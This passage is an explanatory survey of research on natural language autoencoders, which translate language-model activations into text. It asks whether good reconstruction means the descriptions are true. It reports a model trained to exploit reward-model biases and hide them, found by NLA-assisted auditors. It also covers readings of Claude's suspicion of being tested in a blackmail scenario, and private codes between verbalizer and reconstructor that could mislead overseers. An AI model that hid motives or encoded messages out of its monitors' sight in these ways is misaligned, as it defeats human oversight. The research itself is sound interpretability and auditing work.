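A penalty keeps the text readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe it as a measure of how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word have moved from those it had after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's reward is

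Reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × (distance from the warm-start verbalizer),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A description in a private code might produce a better reconstruction, but it would lose reward for being unlike the summaries that the verbalizer first learned to write.

### What the loss doesn't require

The loss doesn't measure whether the text is readable or true, so it would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising. The warm start and the penalty make the text readable, but neither tests whether a description is true of the activation.

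The verbalizer could also get a low loss by copying the original text, since the reconstructor could then process it much as the studied model did. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens (words or word fragments), so the verbalizer can't copy longer training texts in full, and many are longer. But it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, an independent project by Chalnev using nearly the same method, reports a description in which Sarah gives away marbles, when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob. Yet in a test with 1,000 activations, the activation rebuilt from a description was closest to the correct original 95.7% of the time. Descriptions can evidently be specific enough to identify an activation and still get names and objects wrong, which is the basis of Šekrst and Geld's objection to the method.

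### Tests with known answers

Since the loss doesn't guarantee true descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence. They first used five tasks where they could work out in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implied it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another of the tasks. The model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the description should reveal which.

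Scores on the five tasks improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification task, training on reconstruction raised the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 only from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability on that task came from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The results help to compare one NLA with another, but they don't show that anyone needs an NLA to get this information.

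A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more informative descriptions. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a fair comparison. But Bazzani and Mossing found in a single smaller model that some scores fell with longer training while reconstruction kept improving.

To look for a hidden code, the researchers altered finished descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. If the verbalizer had encoded information in the order of its points or in particular words, then shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French should have destroyed it. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Replacing the descriptions with short summaries lowered it much more, but summaries also remove ordinary information, so this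 isn't clear evidence of a code. The tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but weaker evidence against one based on the choice of topics or names, which would survive translation.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

In the carrot couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written its rhyme. To test whether this reflected something that affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second:

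Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added a scaled version of Δ to Claude's real activation at the end of the first line. When the scale was large enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit". One new ending was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were incoherent.

This shows that the difference between the descriptions corresponds to something that can change Claude's output. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the push may only have made that word more likely.

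A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and again added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they pushed the activation in a random direction. The edit contained no odd number for Claude to repeat, so the activation probably carried information about what earned the reward. But small changes to the prompt altered Claude's choice, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

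### Replies in Russian

NLA descriptions also led the researchers to a fault they could confirm without an NLA. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

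The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that Claude had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

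The faulty examples are stronger evidence than a description that merely sounds right, because they existed regardless of what the verbalizer wrote. They support the general idea that Claude was representing the user as a Russian speaker, but not every detail of the descriptions. This case is also a published success, so we can't use it to estimate how often such leads are wrong.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method for tracing the model's computation supported this account.

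### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

For a more systematic test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to misbehave. It was first trained on invented documents about a research paper listing 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide this.

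An AI auditor questioned the model to find the motive behind its odd habits. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

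The improvement is large in relative terms, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA helped them connect the odd habits to a single motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When auditors could search the collection containing the invented documents without the later training data mixed in, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs trained on a later layer did not reveal the motive.

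The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it already contained information about the invented paper. Its mentions of reward-model biases may have come partly from that information and not only from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, because either source reveals what the misbehaving model learned, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions accurately report activations.

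### Checking a suspicion that nobody can observe

Developers want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it might behave differently in real use. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention suspecting a test, but an NLA description contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

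The researchers checked such readings by making three changes that should raise or lower the suspicion and looking for matching changes in the descriptions. They sampled 50 positions from Claude's responses in each conversation and counted the conversation as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186.

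| Change | Expected suspicion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real use instead of a test | Lower | Suspicion in under 1% of ordinary conversations and 2 of 50 coding sessions, but in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 tests |
| Pushing Claude's activations towards or away from awareness of a test | Higher or lower | Higher and lower, as expected, on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Lower or unchanged on all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be chance |

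On seven of the ten tests with readings above 5%, Claude never mentioned a suspicion in its own words. The descriptions showed signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing tests.

Together, the three results make it likely that the descriptions track something related to testing, but it is less clear what. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond to the same changes. The percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 positions. On the blackmail test, Claude mentioned its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it, apparently because the sampled positions usually missed the few relevant words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

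Asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the question itself might prompt it to notice clues it had not put together earlier, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific claims that their source contradicts or does not support. One description of the carrot rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The researchers could catch this error because they had the prompt. To learn which claims are safer to believe, they had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each one for context support, meaning whether the text given to the model being explained supports it.

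Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of nearby words, so the researchers look for recurring themes and give less weight to a detail that appears once.

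The reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The researchers tested whether false claims help it rebuild the activation less than true ones do, by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was noisy within individual texts. False claims related to the subject also helped more than unrelated ones. For example, if a passage is about Korean history, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle may still bring the reconstruction closer to the right activation.

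It has also done badly at grading text from other sources. In May 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public NLAs, gave a reconstructor labels that other methods had produced for sparse autoencoder components, and compared its output with those components. The scores were almost always very bad. The test may be more to blame than the labels, because the reconstructor had learned to produce whole activations from descriptions in its partner's style.

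The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout the original training, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding truth directly by adding a judge near the end of training. The judge was a language model that compared each description with the text before the activation and with several continuations that the studied model might write. Accuracy improved substantially. Earlier, when they had rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Even in the improved version, the judge scored only claims it could check against text. They told it to neither reward nor penalize claims about the studied model's inner state.

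## Does successful decoding show that an explanation is true?

Suppose a loan officer asks a clerk to fetch "the application from 14 Mill Lane, which the model refused because of low income". The clerk can find the file from the address alone, and so would bring the same file even if the model had actually refused the application because of its postcode. Finding the right file shows that the description was specific enough to identify it, but doesn't show that everything in the description was true.

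Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In an NLA, a verbalizer describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. When Anthropic announced the method, it called an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld reply that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation.

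### Identifying an activation and describing it

For example, a description might claim that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim alone may give the reconstructor enough information to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording happened to alter the rebuilt activation.

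An intervention can distinguish these claims. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal component that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is evidence that Claude used its representation of Texas to reach "Austin". If Claude had still answered "Austin" after the replacement, that would have been evidence against this explanation.

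That internal state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first helps a reader understand how Claude got from the question to the answer. The two descriptions would still score equally if a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this example is idealised, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not rebuild it identically.

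Šekrst and Geld interpret the claim-deletion results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in the same way, concluding that the score measures closeness. Deleting a false claim about the right subject hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false claim about an unrelated subject, whereas a score that penalised falsehood would change equally in both cases. Their conclusion goes a little too far. True claims helped most on average, so the score has some relation to truth. But the deleted claims were all about the input text, and nobody tested whether the score depends on the truth of claims about what an activation does.

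### Training an NLA on false statements

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that shows how inaccurate explanations can be even when reconstruction succeeds. Zhang and Turner trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the warm-start examples, which Claude wrote.

The first experiments added useless remarks to the examples. In one version, every example ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to end every description this way, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reconstruction training, about an eighth of the total. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its metaphors. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, and remarks about Carthage don't help the reconstructor,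 so training replaces them with something more useful.

False statements can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove them. In the most revealing version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in the examples false. They later had a language model split the NLA's descriptions into claims and score each one by whether the input text supported it. They call this "plausibility", which is the same as context support in this reference.

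| Warm-start examples | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Context support after warm start | Context support at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started on false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although the context did not support 99.3% of its claims. The share of the normal NLA's claims that the context supported also fell by almost two-thirds while its reconstruction improved. If reconstruction rewarded true statements about the text, that share should have risen.

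The researchers suggest two reasons. First, a few true details may provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when told to make everything false, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of a description that deals with this word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on that part reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may still have varied with the text in a regular way, so that a reconstructor could learn what they usually indicate. For an article about exercise, for example, the NLA described a book about designing exercise programmes.

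Because the last words were correct, the experiment doesn't show that completely false descriptions could do equally well. It also used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. But it shows that two NLAs can have nearly the same FVE even when one makes about ten times as many supported claims as the other.

### More information and more confabulation

A description can make false claims and still be informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the two separately while they trained NLAs for three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They used a language model as three separate judges and controlled what each one saw:

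- The utility judge reads the description without the original text and answers questions. It might have to name the topic, pick the real continuation of the text from ten options, or predict whether the model will answer a user or refuse.
- The support judge reads the description and the text, and checks each claim against the text.
- The writing judge reads only the description and counts faults such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

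One text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. The description would help the utility judge answer a question about the topic, but it fails with the other two judges.

As reconstruction improved, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims and more writing faults. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. These correlations can't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, since anything else that changed steadily during training would correlate with FVE too.

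The descriptions also became more informative about specifics as well as the general topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that imply different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the utility judge assigned to the correct answer with the right description and with the description of the other text. Before reconstruction training, the probability was typically two to three times as high with the right description. After a few hundred training steps, it was three to eleven times as high.

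The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models show the same combination. The support judge found more than 75% of the claims it assessed unsupported or contradicted, yet the utility judge picked the real continuation at least 96% of the time. A program could therefore use these descriptions to sort texts well, even though a person who believed each claim would usually be wrong.

### What point reconstruction can't reward

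Lek and colleagues found that the usual training also gives no reward for some true and useful information. In their example, an activation consists of just two numbers and is equally likely to be any of these four:

- right: (1, 0)
- left: (−1, 0)
- up: (0, 1)
- down: (0, −1)

Suppose the activation is "right" and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This is true and eliminates half the possibilities. But the reconstructor must output a single point of length 1, like the activations. If it outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation is "right" and 2² = 4 when the activation is "left", an average of 2. If it outputs "up", the squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 in both cases. With no description at all, the best possible average is also 2, so writing "horizontal" doesn't reduce the average error.

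The general rule for activations of length 1 is

Lowest average error = 2 − 2 × ‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description, and ‖μ‖ is its length. In the example, μ is (0, 0) with or without the word "horizontal", because left and right cancel out just as all four directions do. A description earns more only if it changes the length of this average.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the noise has moved the true activation from (1, 0) to (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to up as to right. If the typical size of the noise is 0.6 in each direction, the reconstructor should give right a probability of 51% and up 44% from the noisy copy alone. The word "horizontal" rules out up and raises the probability of right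 to over 95%. The best estimate moves from about (0.48, 0.41) to (0.91, 0), and its squared error falls from 0.44 to 0.01, so the verbalizer now gains from writing "horizontal".

Flow-NLA calculates the reward over many noise levels. When there is hardly any noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without a description. It again predicts a single point when its input is almost all noise. Most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between.

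| Studied model | Claims without context support, usual NLA | Claims without context support, Flow-NLA | Writing faults per description, usual NLA | Writing faults per description, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful, though predictions of how the model would respond to users got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. This is progress, but most of the claims still lacked support.

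We also don't know why Flow-NLA confabulates less. The four-direction example explains why the usual training neglects some true information, but Flow-NLA's reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true either. If the verbalizer wrote "vertical" for every horizontal activation, the reconstructor could learn that it meant horizontal, and the reward would be just as high. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may keep favouring unsupported wording, and that other differences between their training runs may have affected the comparison.

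### Which claims the score depends on

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced their specific claims with false alternatives one at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. Paraphrasing a description did little damage, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore came mainly from the general subject.

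The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to small changes. In a control test with a topic that the activation definitely contained, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. A probe that read the activations directly was about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject, which suggests that many details were absent from the activation and the verbalizer filled them in.

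A claim may be false even when the reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where every fact was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction relied on. For example, the verbalizer might write "wool" whenever a merchant sells salt, and the reconstructor would learn to decode "wool" as salt. One code used wording about a fact the studied model had not yet read. A separately trained reconstructor relied much less on the false wording but still relied on the true claims, so swapping reconstructors is a practical way to detect such codes.

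Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. This raised the reward, but mostly because the verbalizer learned to merge and repackage its sentences. It did help to train the studied model so that a simple probe could read chosen facts from its activations. New NLAs then described those facts almost perfectly in the artificial scenes. In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, they got 44% to 46% right, compared with almost none before.

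People can also check the descriptions against the probe. When Dingeto edited descriptions to get a high reconstruction score while misstating these facts, the probe still distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The same kind of probe on an ordinarily trained model scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. But the method covers only facts chosen in advance, so it wouldn't reveal a motive nobody thought to include.

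### Finding the right conversation

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. The argument comes from research on emergent communication, which studies the signals that agents develop when a task rewards them for understanding one another. The agents can succeed at such a task even if their signals mean nothing to outsiders.

Suppose a verbalizer starts writing "postcode" wherever it would have written "income", and "income" wherever it would have written "postcode". Its reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. If V is the original verbalizer, R is the original reconstructor and s is the swap, then

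R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

Every activation h still leads to the same reconstruction, so FVE doesn't change. But a loan officer who read the new descriptions would get the reason wrong every time. The proof shows only that such a swap is possible. In practice, the warm start and the penalty on unusual writing make it unlikely. Denamganaï accepts that FVE and readability may be correlated among the NLAs that people actually train.

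In the retrieval test in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, 95.7% of rebuilt activations were closest to the correct original. The post warns that this is mainly evidence that the round trip from activation to description and back works, and little evidence that the descriptions are good. A description may therefore identify the right activation without describing it accurately.

Denamganaï tested what an outside reader can learn from the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using just under 100 conversations for each. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions that changed one or two facts, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright". Another language model judged which account best fitted the NLA's description.

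For Qwen, the judge could usually tell which conversation the NLA was describing. It ranked the true account above accounts of other conversations 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. It ranked the true account above altered versions of the same account only 62% of the time. It still did so 56% of the time when given the description of an unrelated conversation, presumably because some of the altered versions sounded odd. The right description therefore closed about 12% of the gap between 56% and a perfect score for Qwen, and about a quarter of the corresponding gap for Gemma. A judge that read the conversation itself was almost always right.

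Private codes don't explain this failure. Gemma's reconstructor did at least as well with the Qwen NLA's descriptions as Qwen's own did. With the Gemma NLA's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's in one form of the test, but not when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. The details may have been hard to find in the activation itself. A probe applied directly to Qwen's activations closed only 17% of the gap, and most of this gain disappeared after paraphrasing. Each activation came from a single position near the end of a conversation, which may not be enough to summarise it.

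### Does a description add anything to the text?

Anyone who could read the conversation could have passed Denamganaï's test without an NLA. A description is worth more if it contains privileged information, meaning something about the model that one can learn from its internal state but not from its input or by questioning it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined whether earlier tests required such information. They studied two methods of turning activations into text that are older than NLAs. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without extra training.

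A typical question asked for the currency of a country named in the input. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the input text but no activations.

| What the answer was based on | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, read by LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, read by Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better on average than reading the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the six question types. In other experiments, the studied model and the model describing it knew different facts, and the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge. A description may therefore include which country someone in the text comes from even if the studied model never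 represented that fact.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to the same two causes, paraphrasing nearby text and the reader's own abilities. But some results are hard to explain this way. Karvonen and colleagues found that activation oracles could recover facts and harmful tendencies that a model had learned through extra training, even though these did not appear in the input. Descriptions can therefore contain privileged information, but a test can't show whether they do if anyone can pass it by reading the input.

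Denamganaï's second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which can't be determined from the text of the conversation. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Denamganaï separated these cases by running each question without the hint.

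A probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish the two kinds of case, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 across the two models and two sets of questions. None of the NLAs' 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The activation contained the relevant information, but the NLAs left it out. They might have mentioned the hint at another position, but Denamganaï did not test this. Bazzani and Mossing also built a test of whether NLAs reveal that a hint misled a model. They report better results on their auditing tests with an extended set of NLAs that can use several layers and positions, so restricting NLAs to one activation may be part of the problem.

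### How strong are the replies?

The worst figures come from small models. For the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and other entities, and 24% of claims about details. For the small Qwen NLA, it supported only 7.6% of claims overall. When Lek and colleagues tested Anthropic's released NLAs, the share of unsupported claims was 93% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 83% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and 76% for both the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Larger models seem to do better, but these models also differ in other ways, and the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

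The Opus figures support the advice to read descriptions for recurring themes and distrust the details. When descriptions kept mentioning Russian before Claude switched to it, the exact wording hardly mattered. But more than a third of the thematic claims also lacked support, and a theme is often obvious from the text. The oversight questions for which an NLA is most needed can also depend on a detail, such as whether the postcode or the income led to a refusal.

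Interventions provide better evidence. For example, editing "rabbit" to "mouse" often changed Claude's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words in such cases point to states that affect the output. But they argue that this evidence came from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a misleading word that pointed to the same state. They are also cautious about the experiment in which "reward" became "penalty". Claude may have responded as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers were penalised, so the result doesn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

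Šekrst and Geld propose making such tests routine. In their example, a researcher would edit the claim that the model is softening bad news, then rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation hardly changed, the score gave the claim no support, and the researcher would mark it as unverified. If it did change, the researcher would apply the difference to the model and see whether its replies became blunter, as the claim predicts. They would also list claims about an activation's role separately from claims that identify the activation, so readers could see which ones the score supports.

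Such a test could refute a claim, which the reconstruction score alone can't do. But passing it would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because several explanations of an activation may predict the same change. For example, blunter replies would fit both "the model is softening bad news" and "the model is being polite".

### Claims about the model's reasoning

Suppose an NLA description of a loan application reads, "The applicant lives in the north of the city, and the model is treating this as a sign of risk." A judge can check the address against the application but can't check the claim about risk, because the application's text is the same whether the model uses the address or ignores it. Lek and colleagues therefore exclude claims about hidden computation from their support score, along with predictions about what text comes next.

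Context support can also be a poor guide to what an activation contains. A strict check against the text would have rejected the word "rabbit" in the description of the carrot couplet because Claude hadn't written it yet, but Claude later used it. And if the verbalizer guesses well, a description can correctly repeat a sentence from the input that the activation no longer contains. So the finding that 92% of an NLA's claims lacked support doesn't mean that 92% of its claims about the model's reasoning would be false.

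Confabulation about the text is still a reason for caution, because the same verbalizer also writes the claims that people can't check. Šekrst and Geld suggest using the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate on uncheckable ones. They admit that the two rates may differ, so calling it a minimum is an assumption. The assumption is sensible for an auditor who would do more harm by trusting a false description than by ignoring a true one.

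The estimate becomes less useful once developers train NLAs to make fewer false claims about the text. Bazzani and Mossing did this with a judge that neither rewarded nor penalised claims about the model's inner state. The error rate for claims about the text, which people can measure, may then fall while the error rate for claims about the inner state, which they can't measure, stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend checking important claims by other means, and for the Russian replies they could search the training data. Šekrst and Geld point out that this advice is hardest to follow where it is most needed. If a description suggests that a deployed model is hiding a goal, there may be no faulty training example to find, and the model's own denial would prove nothing.

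## Can the facts and rules of a domain replace human agreement?

People who can't check an explanation directly against a model's internal state may still be able to check it against the subject the model deals with. For example, a bank has records of who repaid their loans, and a hospital has test results and textbooks. Researchers often call an explanation that passes such a check "consistent with its domain", but this can mean three different things. The table applies each meaning to the explanation "low income" for a refused loan.

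| What the explanation has to fit | How someone would check "low income" |
| --- | --- |
| An expert's opinion | Ask an experienced loan officer whether income is a sensible reason |
| Facts established independently of the reader | Use repayment records to see whether people with low incomes repay less often |
| What the setting requires of an explanation | Find out whether income was really a main reason for the refusal, as US law requires |

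Asking the loan officer still relies on human agreement, though she is a better-informed judge. Repayment records don't depend on her opinion, but they describe borrowers, not the bank's model. The explanation "low income" could fit the records perfectly and still be false because the model used the postcode. The legal requirement doesn't depend on her opinion either, and it concerns the model's actual reasons.

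### Expert opinion as a checklist

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) turns expert opinion into an automatic score for language models' explanations. Experts approved a list of criteria for each of seven tasks. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are at greater risk. A language model splits each explanation into claims and compares them with the criteria. A claim scores 1 if it fully matches a criterion, 0.5 if it partly matches one, and 0 if it matches none or the input doesn't support the claim. The explanation's score is the average of its claims' scores.

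Suppose two models both correctly predict sepsis. The explanation of the first prediction lists a temperature of 102°F and a fast heart rate, and the explanation of the second lists the patient's age, 37. The first explanation scores higher. If the second model relied on age, its explanation is accurate, but the score can't show this because scoring doesn't involve changing the age and rerunning the model. Havaldar and colleagues present expert alignment as a separate quality from faithfulness, so they don't claim that the score measures both.

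They tested six language models in January 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology and from 0.22 to 0.77 in medicine, depending on the model, task and prompt. More accurate models did not consistently score higher. The criteria are less personal than one loan officer's opinion, but only ten experts worked on them. An OpenAI research tool drafted the criteria from published literature, and the experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged.

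### Tests with a known answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that "the right answer" could mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence the model's prediction. The two differ whenever the model has learned something other than the true rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose the model's behaviour as their standard and used artificial data because they could change it cleanly.

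In one test, each example had three features between 0 and 1, and its label was "yes" if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

Researchers trained a network on about 4 million examples. They lowered one feature at a time by 0.01 and recorded how much the network's output changed, which gave them a reference explanation. For a second test, they removed parts such as the wings from silhouettes of invented birds. A third test used number sequences that traced the birds' outlines.

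One of their scores takes the smaller of the two importance values that the reference and the explanation give each feature, then adds these up. If the reference gives three features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the explanation gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows average scores for five of the nine methods, with a dash for each combination they did not test.

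| Method | Three features | Bird silhouettes | Outline sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.98 | 0.38 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.38 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| RISE | – | 0.34 | 0.52 |

No method did well everywhere, and the gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change, and the reference is the response to a change of 0.01, so the two should be nearly equal. Integrated gradients compared each example with one whose features were all 0, so its lower score may mean that it measured something different rather than that it was wrong. Artificial data remove the human judge, but researchers still have to decide what the reference should measure.

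Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, dealt with this by calculating a separate reference for each family of methods. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The researchers trained a network to predict the three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions explained 99.99% of the variation. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate, without using the network, how strongly the true forecast depends on each variable. They compared these results with explanations of the network and found that the explanations could differ most from the physics where the network forecast best.

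An accurate explanation of a network can contradict the rules of its domain, because a network can give nearly the right values while responding wrongly to changes in its input. Suppose the true rule is y = x and a network has learned y = x + 0.01 sin(100x). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, but its slope varies between 0 and 2, while the slope of the true rule is always 1. An accurate explanation of the network's sensitivity would therefore contradict the true rule almost everywhere.

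*From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes a similar case in which models predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics. An explanation that said those models used Newton's laws would be consistent with physics but wrong about the models. For the same reason, *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answers derived from artificial data are trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand, so that they know how it produces its outputs.

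### Features marked by experts

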